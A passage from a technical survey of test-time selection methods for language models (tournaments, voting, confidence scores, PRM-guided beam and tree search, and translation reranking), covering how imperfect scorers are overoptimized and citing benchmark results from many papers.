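The formula is equivalent to p′ = p + (2a − 1)·p(1−p), so every round raises p as long as a is above one half. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, used this to prove that the tournament's success rate approaches 100% as n grows, even with a single judgment per match. The proof assumes that the reference model sometimes produces a correct answer. It also assumes that the judge beats chance on every pair of a correct and a wrong answer, which is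 much harder to satisfy.

In a test of the method on GPQA, a mixture of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models wrote the answers and judged each pair four times. Accuracy rose from 45% to 55% as n grew to 64. With QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering, accuracy rose from 60% to 72% at n = 16 on a subset of the questions. Judging takes several times as many model calls as writing the answers, but the mixture did better with 8 candidates and 28 judgments than with a majority vote among 64 candidates.

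Accuracy levelled off far below 100%. When the team kept only questions on which the judge had beaten chance in an earlier run, accuracy rose from 55% to 80%. They suggest that side-by-side comparison helps most where the judge can check one line of reasoning against another, as in engineering, and helps little where the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

### When the judge gets worse in later rounds

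The formula uses the same a in every round, but the wrong answers that survive are the ones the judge is worst at rejecting. In an invented example, 30% of the candidates are correct, 60% are plainly wrong and 10% are wrong but persuasive. The judge picks a correct answer over a plainly wrong one 75% of the time, but over a persuasive one only 40% of the time. Persuasive answers beat plainly wrong ones 80% of the time. In the first round the judge is right on 70% of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, as before.

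| Candidates | Judge's accuracy in the final round | Final answer correct | Final answer correct if accuracy stayed at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 38% | 38% |
| 8 | 62% | 53% | 58% |
| 32 | 50% | 56% | 76% |
| 128 | 43% | 50% | 89% |
| 1,024 | 40% | 36% | 97% |

Overoptimization can occur without a reward model. Extra judgments don't help against a persuasive wrong answer. If each judgment has a 40% chance of being right, the majority of five independent judgments has only a 32% chance.

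Chen and colleagues also analyzed a league, in which each candidate meets several random opponents and the one with the highest average win rate is chosen. In the example, a correct answer wins 64% of its matches on average and a persuasive one 71%, so a large league also returns a persuasive answer. But if persuasive answers beat plainly wrong ones only 60% of the time, their average drops to 59%. A large league would then return a correct answer, while a large knockout tournament would still return a persuasive one. On GPQA the two formats performed about equally well.

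A tournament gives no protection against overoptimization if its judge follows one hidden score. If the judge always picks the longer and neater answer, for instance, the longest and neatest candidate wins whatever the pairings. The tournament returns the same winner as best-of-n with that score, so all the results from order statistics apply. The earlier reward model with the faulty top 5% ordered about 90% of random pairs correctly, but a knockout tournament among 64 candidates judged by its ranking would return a worthless answer 96% of the time.

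### Judges that write out their reasoning

Comparison can still be better than scoring if seeing two answers together makes mistakes easier to find. In *PairJudge RM*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on 432,000 comparisons of mathematics solutions. The judge works through both solutions in writing and marks each as correct or incorrect. The tournament pairs only solutions with different final answers, since a match between two solutions with the same answer can't change the result.

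The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. EurusRM-7B has the best average of the reward models that score whole solutions.

| Reference model | Selection rule | n = 16 | n = 32 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Best-of-n with EurusRM-7B | 55.2% | 53.4% | 53.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Majority vote | 57.0% | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PairJudge tournament | 61.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% |
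| Llama-3.1-70B | Best-of-n with EurusRM-7B | 68.0% | 66.6% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Majority vote | 70.2% | 72.8% | 73.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | PairJudge tournament | 72.2% | 75.6% | 77.4% |

The tournament was still improving at n = 64, but that is only six rounds. On harder Olympiad problems its lead over majority voting was small, at 33.9% against 32.8% averaged over three reference models and three budgets. Reading two answers at once doesn't seem to be enough for good selection, since another model that scored pairs without written reasoning had the lowest average of all the reward models on MATH-500. Training data may also matter, because PairJudge was trained on mathematics and some of its competitors are general-purpose scorers.

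In *GenSelect*, Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) gave a reasoning model up to 16 solutions at once and asked it to pick the best one. Choosing among 64 solutions this way takes five comparisons instead of 63 pairwise ones. They tested the method on 256 competition problems, using QwQ-32B both to write the solutions and to choose among them.

| Rule for choosing among 64 solutions | Accuracy |
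|---|---|
| Majority vote | 68.4% |
| QwQ-32B grades each solution separately | 69.1% |
| GenSelect, one run | 72.1% |
| GenSelect, majority of eight runs | 73.4% |
| Perfect selection | 85.2% |

Even the best rule returned a wrong answer on about 30 problems where the pool contained a correct one. Accuracy barely changed when the judge saw 2, 4 or 8 solutions at a time instead of 16.

The team also tested whether the computation would be better used to generate more solutions. With DeepSeek-R1, 16 solutions and 16 runs of GenSelect reached 87.1%, while a vote among 32 solutions reached 84.4%. With 4 solutions and 4 runs of GenSelect, the score was 82.4%, while a vote among 8 solutions reached 82.8%, a difference of one problem.

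*GenSelect* relies on large reasoning models without special training. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train small models to select among candidates. Selection suits reinforcement learning because a developer can check every candidate once, in advance, whereas a model that merges several candidates into a new answer needs each new answer checked.

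### Majority voting

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, returns the candidates' most common final answer. It uses no scorer that a bad answer could exploit. But as n grows, the vote converges on the reference model's most common answer, even if that answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that produces the correct answer 45% of the time and one particular wrong answer 46% of the time. A vote among 100 samples is then right about 46% of the time, and a vote among 10,000 about 15%. With still more samples, the accuracy approaches zero.

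With many samples, voting almost always picks the model's most common answer to a question, so average accuracy levels off at the share of questions where that answer is correct. This is probably why voting accuracy stopped rising at 58.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Voting can still be more accurate than selecting answers with a mediocre scorer. In the MATH-500 tests by Liu and colleagues, voting averaged 69.4%, while the best of eight reward models averaged 66.3%. Voting also beat the best reward model on the Olympiad problems, 32.8% to 30.0%, even though single answers were correct only 12% to 36% of the time, depending on the reference model. A correct answer can win the vote without a majority, as long as no wrong answer is more common.

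### Combining votes with scores

*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses voting to decide which scores to trust. The system draws n answers, groups those with the same final answer, and drops every group that makes up less than a share α of the pool. It then returns the answer from the remaining group with the highest average score.

The threshold limits the harm from scoring errors. If the reference model gives an answer with probability at least α, a scoring error of e on it adds at least α·e² to the mean squared error ε². The error e therefore can't exceed ε/√α, which is 0.07 for ε = 0.01 and α = 0.02. This limit doesn't apply to rarer answers, and best-of-n finds more of them as n grows. Because the limit doesn't depend on n, the thresholded method is scaling-monotonic.

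However, the correct answer must itself pass the threshold. The theorem sets α at three quarters of the probability that the reference model gives the correct answer, but a developer doesn't know that probability. The theorem also requires many samples. If the probability is 5%, it takes about 5,900 samples to bring the part of the bound that covers unlucky draws below 0.01.

In the tests, Qwen3-4B wrote 2,000 answers to each GSM8K problem and 500 to each problem from MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, scored the answers.

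| Rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 83.6% | 83.6% | 53.3% |
| Majority vote | 82.7% | 86.4% | 36.7% |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 0.005 | 85.3% | 86.8% | 53.3% |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 0.015 | 86.2% | 87.4% | 50.0% |

At n = 500, a threshold of 0.005 removes only answers that came up once or twice. This was enough to gain 3.2 points over best-of-n on MATH-500, but only 0.4 points over plain voting. As n increased from 100 to 2,000 on the AIME problems, best-of-n tended to get worse, while Best-of-Majority stayed roughly level from n = 200 onward. But the AIME set has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes accuracy by 3.3 points.

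*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) reverses the two steps. From a pool of n scored answers, the system draws thousands of random subsets of size m, with replacement, and takes the highest-scoring answer in each. It then returns the final answer that wins most often. This needs no further model calls. If best-of-m returns the correct answer 45% of the time and each wrong answer at most 20% of the time, a single run of best-of-m is wrong more often than not, but the most frequent winner is almost always right.

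The method works only if the subset size m is much smaller than n. With m = n, the top-scoring answer appears in about 63% of the subsets and wins all of them, so the rule gives the same result as best-of-n. With n = 128 and m = 11, roughly the square root of n, that answer appears in only 8% of the subsets, so one badly overrated answer is unlikely to decide the vote.

Rakhsha and colleagues compared the rules at n = 128 on five benchmarks, with three reference models and two reward models. Their method beat best-of-n in 25 of the 30 combinations. On MATH-500 the gain ranged from 2.5 to 11.4 points. The largest gain came with Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM, where accuracy rose from 51.6% to 62.9%. A simpler rule that adds up the scores for each final answer also reached 62.9% there, but it was less reliable elsewhere. On one set of common-sense questions it fell to 54.9%, while best-of-n and the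 new method both scored above 77%.

A vote among subset winners can still favor a wrong answer, and it then returns that answer nearly every time. Small subsets also make a good scorer less useful when correct answers are rare. If 1 answer in 50 is correct, a pool of 128 contains a correct one 92% of the time, but a subset of 11 contains one only 20% of the time.

### Confidence scores from the reference model

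At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so a system can derive a score from these numbers at almost no cost. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, measure how far the probabilities are from uniform. For a vocabulary of V tokens with probabilities p_j, one step contributes

−(1/V) · Σ log(V·p_j),

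and self-certainty is the average over all steps of the answer.

With a vocabulary of four tokens, the score is 0 when all four are equally likely. It is 2.1 when one token has a probability of 97% and the others have 1% each, but 3.6 when two tokens have just under 50% each and the other two have 0.01% each. The score therefore depends more on how close to zero the probabilities of the unlikely tokens are than on how sure the model is of its first choice.

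Among 64 answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B, correct solutions to MATH problems had higher average self-certainty than wrong ones. The average log-probability of the chosen tokens, an older measure, separated them less clearly and gave higher scores to responses that contained no final answer. Selecting by self-certainty alone was less accurate than majority voting at the same n on math problems with clear answers. Kang and colleagues warn that some samples have spuriously high confidence, the same problem that best-of-n has with a reward model.

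Their remedy is a weighted vote in which the answer at confidence rank r among n gets (n − r + 1)^p votes. Setting p = 0 gives ordinary voting, and a very large p selects the most confident answer. With six answers and p = 1, suppose the most confident answer is 12, the next two are 15 and the last three are 18. Confidence alone picks 12 and a plain vote picks 18. The weighted vote gives 6 votes to 12, 9 to 15 and 6 to 18, so it picks 15.

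*Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) introduced DeepConf, a similar method for long chains of reasoning. It scores each step by averaging −log p over only the most likely tokens. According to *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the original method uses the top 20. DeepConf can rate a chain by its least confident stretch, so one doubtful passage lowers the chain's score. It keeps the most confident 10% or 90% of the chains and takes a confidence-weighted vote. It can also abandon a chain when its confidence drops too low, and stop sampling once the answers agree well enough.

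There is little evidence on whether selecting by these scores makes performance decline at large n. Kang and colleagues report that self-certainty keeps working well as n grows, but their comparison of confidence measures stopped at 64 samples. DeepConf's offline comparison used only one budget, 512 chains per problem, so it can't show whether performance rises and then falls. Filtering and voting should at least help limit any decline, because a vote among the top 10% of 512 chains draws on about 51 of them.

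### Short answers and open-ended tasks

Most of these experiments use problems with a short answer that a program can check. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026), which retested DeepConf with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, also used GSM8K and multiple-choice questions. Voting and its hybrids depend on such answers because the system has to recognize when two candidates agree. In a task like writing cover letters, every candidate would be different, so a measure of similarity would have to replace the vote count.

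Universal self-consistency is an attempt to extend voting to free text, in which the model reads all the candidates and chooses the most consistent one. Kang and colleagues cite evidence that its accuracy on GSM8K dropped between n = 8 and n = 16, and found it can be ineffective with small models. GenSelect was stable with 16 solutions at a time, but its judges were much stronger reasoning models.

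Kang and colleagues also report that self-certainty clearly beat universal self-consistency on open-ended tasks. But the benchmarks they list cover mathematics, code reasoning and code generation, and tests can check a program even when no two programs match. In advice or essays, a model may be very confident when it repeats a common misconception, and there is no answer key to expose the mistake.

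Tournaments and GenSelect can run on any kind of text, but without an answer key, a judge that favors long and confident essays would look as successful as a good one. To detect this bias, people would have to grade the winners at several values of n, but the tournament experiments described here all relied on answer keys.

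## Selection at every step in beam search, tree search and guided decoding

The selection rules so far choose among finished answers. A system can also select while the model is still writing, by scoring partial answers and continuing only the promising ones. This saves the computation that best-of-n uses to finish solutions that went wrong early, but it relies on an imperfect scorer many times per answer instead of once.

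The scorer is usually a process reward model, which rates the individual steps of a solution. It can also be a value model, which predicts the average reward a partial answer, or prefix, will earn if the reference model finishes it.

### Three kinds of search

Beam search, as Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, ran it, works as follows.

1. Sample N first steps of a solution.
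2. Score each one with the process reward model.
3. Keep the N/M prefixes with the highest scores and drop the rest.
4. Sample M next steps from each kept prefix, which gives N candidates again, and return to step 2 until the solutions are complete.

With N = 16 and M = 4, the search always keeps 4 prefixes (called the beam width here). At the end, it chooses among the 16 finished solutions.

Monte Carlo tree search can return to branches it left earlier. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) describes the search as a loop.

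1. Walk down the tree of prefixes, mostly following high average scores but sometimes trying a neglected branch.
2. Sample new next steps at the end of that path.
3. Let the model finish the solution, and score the result.
4. Add that score to the average of every prefix on the path.

Guided decoding changes how individual tokens are chosen. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) takes the k most likely next tokens, adds w times a reward model's score for the extended text to the language model's own score for each token, and appends the token with the highest total. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a prefix scorer to predict the final reward. The system can multiply each token's probability by e^(λ·predicted reward), or it can draw K continuations of M tokens, keep the one with the highest predicted reward, and repeat. The second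 option is the same as best-of-n when M is the length of the whole answer.

### A limit that multiplies

Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as it would be without selection. If a system instead chooses among K blocks at each of T points, the limit is K at each point and K^T overall. For a 256-token answer built from 16-token blocks, choosing among four blocks each time raises the limit to 4^16, or about 4.3 billion. Best-of-4 generates the same amount of text but has a limit of 4, so blockwise selection loses most of best-of-n's protection against rare harmful answers.

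Mudgal and colleagues bound the KL divergence by multiplying the formula for best-of-n by the number of blocks. With 16 blocks and 4 candidates for each, the bound is 16 · (log 4 − 3/4), or 10.2 nats. The bound for best-of-4 is 0.64 nats, and best-of-n would need about 72,000 samples to reach 10.2. The true divergence may be well below the bound, but repeated selection does optimize the reward more strongly. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025), choosing among 4 candidate blocks every 16 tokens earned more reward than best-of-16 on 256-token answers. The search was maximizing that same reward, so the result shows stronger selection but not necessarily better answers.

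A hypothetical example shows how stronger selection can backfire. A solution takes ten steps. Each step the model writes is sound 88% of the time, plainly wrong 10% of the time, and wrong but persuasive 2% of the time. The scorer ranks persuasive errors above sound steps, and sound steps above plain errors. The search generates k versions of each step and keeps the top-ranked one, and no later step can repair an error. The kept step is sound if none of the k versions is a persuasive error and at least one is sound, which has probability 0.98^k − 0.10^k. The solution is correct if all ten kept steps are sound, which has probability (0.98^k − 0.10^k)^10.

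Best-of-k writes the same amount of text as k complete solutions. Suppose its scorer overrates 2% of complete solutions and ranks the others correctly.

| k | Correct, selection at each of ten steps | Correct, one selection at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 28% |
| 2 | 60% | 47% |
| 4 | 45% | 68% |
| 8 | 20% | 79% |
| 16 | 4% | 72% |

At k = 2, selecting at each step works better than best-of-k because it removes plain errors before they spoil the rest of the solution. From k = 4 on, it works worse because a persuasive error can be selected at any of the ten steps. Best-of-k can also select persuasive errors, but its performance peaks at a larger k and reaches a higher level.

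This search keeps only one prefix, but Joo and Klabjan (2026) also analyzed wider beams in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*. A beam of width w loses every sound prefix only if at least w unsound prefixes outscore all the sound ones. That is less likely than with a single prefix, but a beam that has lost its last sound prefix can't recover it, so the risk still accumulates over the steps. They add that a weak reference model makes this worse because it produces fewer sound candidates and more unsound ones that might score high by chance.

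### Scores for unfinished text

The table assumes that the scorer is as reliable on a step as on a finished solution, but it may be less reliable on steps. Khanov and colleagues scored prefixes with a reward model trained on complete answers. As they raised the weight w, the average reward of the finished answers rose and then fell, even though they measured it with the same reward model that guided the search. Because the proxy itself fell, this isn't overoptimization. Choosing the best-scoring token each time needn't lead to the best-scoring answer. Answers also became less coherent at large w.

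Changing the model that generates the solutions can do similar damage. Snell and colleagues first tried a process reward model trained on human labels for GPT-4's solutions. When Google's PaLM 2 generated the solutions instead, even best-of-n easily exploited the reward model. They suspected that the difference between the two models' solutions was the cause, and they trained a replacement on PaLM 2's solutions.

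Cinquin and colleagues found that a process reward model's scores correlated with the correctness of the final answer at about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. The correlation was also lower on benchmarks the model hadn't been trained on. Some of the drop at earlier steps is unavoidable, because a sound first step can still lead to a wrong answer. Even a perfect estimate of the chance of success would predict the outcome less well early on.

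Small errors can also add up without any maximization. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a model writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and the goal is to sample only strings without a c. With an exact value model, a and b are equally likely. If the value model instead overrates every prefix ending in a by 10%, the guided system writes a 52.4% of the time. The total variation distance between its distribution over strings and the ideal one is about 4% after 4 letters and about 37% after 400. They proved that in this example the distance grows at least in proportion to the square root of the length, until it reaches a constant size.

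### Search against best-of-n

Snell and colleagues compared the methods on 500 problems from MATH, with budgets of up to 256 solutions. Beam search clearly beat best-of-n at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell behind best-of-n. On the easier questions, beam search's accuracy fell as the budget rose from 4 to 256, while best-of-n's didn't. On harder questions beam search stayed ahead, and on the hardest no method helped much. They argue that the scorer is mostly right on easy questions, so more search mainly amplifies its errors, whereas on hard questions the model rarely finds a correct solution without guidance.

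The outputs also showed signs of exploitation. Some solutions ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others had only one or two steps. Lookahead search, a variant that judges a step by first letting the model write a few more, generally did worst at equal computation. The team attributed this to lookahead search being the strongest optimizer, although the extra steps also use up computation.

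Cinquin and colleagues found no gain from search, even at small budgets, when they used Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its matching process reward model on 23 sets of mathematics problems.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, scored at the last step | 72.7% |
| Beam search, width 4 | 71.9% |
| Best of 6 versions of each step | 71.6% |
| Best of 20 versions of each step | 71.2% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
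| Perfect selection from 8 solutions | 79.8% |

The differences between best-of-8, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search aren't statistically significant, but the tree searches generated considerably more text.

Other 2026 results are more favorable. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B with beam search and a process reward model was about as accurate as the 32-billion-parameter version on three mathematics data sets. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) tested a beam of width 4 with 4, 8 or 12 continuations of each prefix. A scorer trained on both step labels and final answers had its largest lead over one trained on final answers alone at 12 continuations, 4.9% on both benchmarks. A third scorer, trained on pseudo-labels, did much worse, and its results varied more with the number of continuations.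 But 12 continuations of 4 prefixes are only 48 candidates, far fewer than the 256 at which Snell and colleagues saw the clearest harm.

### How wide a beam is useful

In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) derived a maximum useful beam width from the scorer's quality. They model one selection among n candidates, exactly one of which is correct. The correct candidate's true quality is higher than the others' by Δ, and the scorer adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every candidate's score.

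The best of the n − 1 wrong candidates benefits from the winner's curse, which raises its expected score by about σ·√(2·log(n−1)). The correct candidate is a single draw and gets no such bonus. Setting the bonus equal to Δ gives the largest useful pool,

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / (2σ²)).

In their searches, each of k kept prefixes gets k continuations, so n = k² and the maximum width is √n̂, rounded down.

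| Quality gap divided by noise, Δ/σ | Largest useful pool n̂ | Maximum width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 2.33 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |

Because of the exponential, improving the scorer helps much more than increasing the width. Cutting the noise by a third, which raises Δ/σ from 2 to 3, makes the useful pool about eleven times as large.

Dalal and colleagues write that search is expected to degrade performance beyond n̂, but their model doesn't imply this. At Δ/σ = 1 the formula allows only a width of 1. With a width of 2, and so four candidates, the correct one still gets the top score 55% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick. With 16 candidates the figures are 26% and 6%. Selection fails more often in a larger pool because the model always puts exactly one correct candidate in it. If the share of correct candidates stays fixed, Gui and colleagues' result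 for Gaussian errors applies, and a larger pool never hurts. The width formula is therefore better read as a cautious rule for when to trust a scorer to find a rare correct step.

The experiments ran the same search with two different scorers on 5,975 questions in ten subjects from the MR-BEN benchmark. One scorer was perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to the model that wrote it. The other was Math-Shepherd, a process reward model.

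| Reference model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Math-Shepherd, width 1 | Math-Shepherd, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

This is good evidence that the scorer decides whether search helps. The evidence that search can do harm is weaker, because the standard errors at width 4 run from 1.3 to 3.7 points. Llama's loss of 5.4 points is only about one and a half times its standard error if the two measurements are independent. The team read the maximum widths off the accuracy curves and didn't measure Δ or σ. With Math-Shepherd, all three models did best at width 4, the widest tested, so the decline predicted for a good scorer hasn't been observed. Testing width 4 on one subject with one random seed already took about a week on a single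 GPU.

If the losses with perplexity are real, they must come from a kind of error that the model leaves out, such as a preference for fluent but wrong steps. On a biology problem, the search dropped the correct path because a wrong one scored 0.009 higher. In 44% of 2,770 selections on that subject, the top two candidates' scores were less than 0.1 apart. Dalal and colleagues suggest checking these margins before widening a beam, since this needs no answer key. But a narrow margin between two correct steps is harmless, so their other suggestion, comparing width 2 with width 1 on graded problems, is more informative.

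### Remedies inside the search

Some remedies vary the beam width. *PRM-BAS* (2025) proposes starting with a wide beam and narrowing it at each step, because the process reward model is least reliable early on, when it has little text to score. For example, a beam might shrink from 8 prefixes to 6, 4 and 2. Snell and colleagues chose the search method and its settings based on question difficulty. With 16 solutions this nearly matched best-of-64, but they didn't count the 2,048 samples per question they used to estimate difficulty.

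Joo and Klabjan allow for scorer error by penalizing similar prefixes, on the assumption that the scorer makes similar errors on them. Their rule keeps the set of prefixes with the largest value of

(sum of scores) − B · √(sum of similarities over all pairs, including each prefix with itself).

Suppose three prefixes score 0.90, 0.88 and 0.80. The first two are near copies, with a similarity of 0.95, and the third has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them. Ordinary beam search with width 2 keeps the near copies. With B = 0.5, their total drops to 0.79, while the first and third together get 0.93, so the search keeps two different approaches. The method sets B from how much the step scores vary within a solution, so it needs no graded answers.

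The table shows accuracy at a budget of 64, with a 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model from Skywork.

| Reference model and test | Best-of-n | Beam search | Beam search with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 88.4% | 87.5% | 89.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GSM8K | 89.6% | 91.4% | 91.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

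The paper's headline improvement of 17–35% over beam search is relative, and it comes in large part from two competition sets of 30 problems each, where accuracy was so low that one or two extra solutions made a large relative gain. On GSM8K and MATH-500, at budgets of 16 and 64, accuracy changed by −0.2 to +4.4 points. When Joo and Klabjan added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the scores on 100 problems, ordinary beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and their rule lost 1.4%. Random noise is an easier test than a systematic error in the scores, which can mislead the search in the same direction at every step.

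Another approach relies more on the finished answer. Monte Carlo tree search scores only complete solutions. In the tests by Cinquin and colleagues, it had the best average rank of the tree searches but didn't beat best-of-8. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyzes a beam search that chooses among prefixes using the language model's token probabilities and applies the reward model only to finished answers. The reward model's errors on unfinished text then don't matter, but any faults in the language model's probabilities affect the search.

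Rohatgi and colleagues developed VGB, an algorithm that can delete text as well as add it. It moves at random through the tree of prefixes, with probabilities that depend on the value model and the reference model. They designed these probabilities so that the value model's errors on prefixes cancel out and, in the long run, only the score of the finished answer determines how often the system returns it. In tests on balanced brackets and on writing test cases for Python programs, VGB came closer to the target distribution than simpler guided sampling. Those tests measure sampling accuracy, so they don't show how much VGB would help on mathematics.

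### Separating the causes of a decline

When accuracy falls at a larger budget, the search may be finding more of the scorer's ordinary errors, and it may also be reaching prefixes unlike the training data, on which the scorer is worse. These experiments can't separate these explanations, because a wider search also changes which prefixes get scored. Dalal and colleagues held the search fixed and changed the scorer, but their scorers differ in more than accuracy. Perplexity covers all the text so far, while Math-Shepherd's score covers only the latest step. Joo and Klabjan's noise test isolates random error at a fixed budget, but it leaves out learned faults and unfamiliar prefixes.

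Repeated completions could separate the causes. Researchers would collect prefixes from plain sampling and from searches of several widths, have the reference model finish each prefix many times, and compare the fraction of correct answers with the prefix's score. If prefixes with the same chance of success get the same average score at every width, the larger budget is only exposing ordinary errors. If the scores become more inflated as the search widens, unfamiliar prefixes are part of the problem. Snell and colleagues already used such completions to train their process reward model, so the method is practical, at least for problems with an answer key.

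## Machine translation, where people judge the selected output

A sentence usually has many good translations, so no program can check a translation against an answer key. But a professional translator can compare the output with the source and mark the errors without knowing how the system chose that output. Researchers were already reranking candidate translations in 2004, and they now use learned quality metrics much like reward models. Each year, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) publishes professional ratings of dozens of systems, some of which use metrics to select among candidate translations.

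Older metrics such as BLEU and chrF count the words or characters that a translation shares with a reference translation written by a person. BLEURT and COMET are neural networks trained on human ratings. *Quality-Aware Translation Models* (2023) notes that such metrics agree with human judgment significantly better than word overlap does. Most of these neural metrics need a reference, which a system doesn't have when it translates a new sentence. Reference-free metrics, such as COMET-QE and CometKiwi, need only the source and the translation.

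### Two ways to select

The first design is best-of-n with a reference-free metric as the proxy reward, which translation researchers call reranking. The second is minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which uses a reference-based metric u and treats the other candidates as the references:

score(y) = (1/n) · Σ u(y, y′).

MBR decoding selects an output by this kind of average alone, while Jinnai and colleagues added it to a reward model's score. Computing the average with a neural metric means comparing every pair of candidates, which takes n² comparisons, or a million per sentence at n = 1,000.

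Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, explain why the second design may be safer. A sample unrelated to the source resembles few of the other samples, so it scores badly. A reference-free metric lacks this check because it scores each candidate alone.

MBR decoding can still overoptimize. As n grows, each candidate's average similarity to the other samples settles at a fixed value, and the method becomes best-of-n with that value as the proxy reward.

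### Gains confirmed by professional translators

Freitag and colleagues drew 1,000 samples per sentence from a translation model and applied MBR decoding separately with each of five metrics. Their baseline was beam search, which here looks for the translation with the highest probability under the model. Professional translators marked the errors, deducting 5 points for each major error and 1 for most minor errors. The table covers English to German. Each metric's score compares the output with a human reference.

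| Metric used to select | Its score for beam search | Its score for the selected output | Error points per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (beam search) | – | – | 2.03 |
| Sentence BLEU | 34.2 | 34.8 | 1.86 |
| chrF | 62.5 | 64.1 | 2.14 |
| YiSi | 85.3 | 86.0 | 2.45 |
| BLEURT v0.1 | 26.8 | 50.0 | 1.57 |
| BLEURT v0.2 | 71.6 | 79.0 | 1.66 |

Each metric's score rose when the team used it to select translations, but the error count fell clearly only with the two BLEURT versions. The count rose with chrF and YiSi, though those differences may be noise.

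Even BLEURT exaggerated the improvement. The selected output scored 79.0 on BLEURT v0.2, higher than the 75.6 for a second professional translation of the same text. But the raters gave the professional translation only 0.39 error points and the selected output more than four times as many.

The result also depended on the reference model. With a model about a quarter of the size, MBR decoding raised BLEURT v0.2 from 69.7 to 70.5 but lowered the average human rating from 4.31 to 3.55 on a scale from 0 to 6. With the larger model, it had raised the rating from 4.47 to 4.67. Freitag and colleagues conclude that the method needs a good pool of candidates.

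### When the metric rises and the ratings fall

The same team reranked the larger model's 1,000 samples with two reference-free metrics, the best of their kind in the 2020 and 2021 WMT metric evaluations.

| System | COMET-QE 2020 | COMET-QE 2021 | Human rating (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 36.0 | 10.9 | 4.47 |
| Reranking by COMET-QE 2020 | 60.6 | 11.9 | 4.05 |
| Reranking by COMET-QE 2021 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 3.44 |
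| Professional translation | 39.7 | 11.4 | not rated |

Each metric scored the other's selections above both the beam search output and the professional translation, so checking with a related metric would have confirmed a gain that the raters did not see. Freitag and colleagues found that some of the selected sentences contained crucial errors or were unrelated to the source.

*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues, 2022) compared reranking with MBR decoding on four translation tasks. It used 200 candidates for reranking but 50 for MBR decoding, because MBR's computation grows quadratically with the number of candidates. It also built a reranker that scores each candidate by a weighted sum of four reference-free metrics and the translation model's log-probability, with the weights tuned to maximize COMET on separate data. People rated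 the resulting translations from 1 to 5.

| Task | Beam search | Reranking by COMET-QE | Tuned reranker | MBR with COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, large model | 4.28 | 4.19 | 4.33 | 4.27 |
| English–Russian, large model | 3.62 | 3.25 | 3.65 | 3.66 |
| English–German, small model | 3.68 | 3.67 | 3.90 | 3.79 |
| English–French, small model | 3.92 | 3.63 | 4.05 | 4.05 |

All three selection rules raised COMET on all four tasks, but reranking by COMET-QE never raised the human rating. For English–Russian, similar gains in COMET came with different changes in the human rating. Reranking by COMET-QE raised COMET by 0.085 and lowered the human rating by 0.37, while MBR decoding raised COMET by 0.088 and barely changed the human rating. In a second study, experts marked individual errors in the Russian translations and counted 80 critical errors after COMET-QE reranking, compared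 with 49 for beam search and 45 for the tuned reranker.

In the 1-to-5 ratings, the gains for the tuned reranker and MBR decoding were statistically significant only on the two tasks with small models. In the error-marking study, which covered only the large models, the tuned reranker's gain for English–Russian was also significant. The large model's German translations had less room for improvement, since beam search already scored 4.28 and the human reference scored 4.51.

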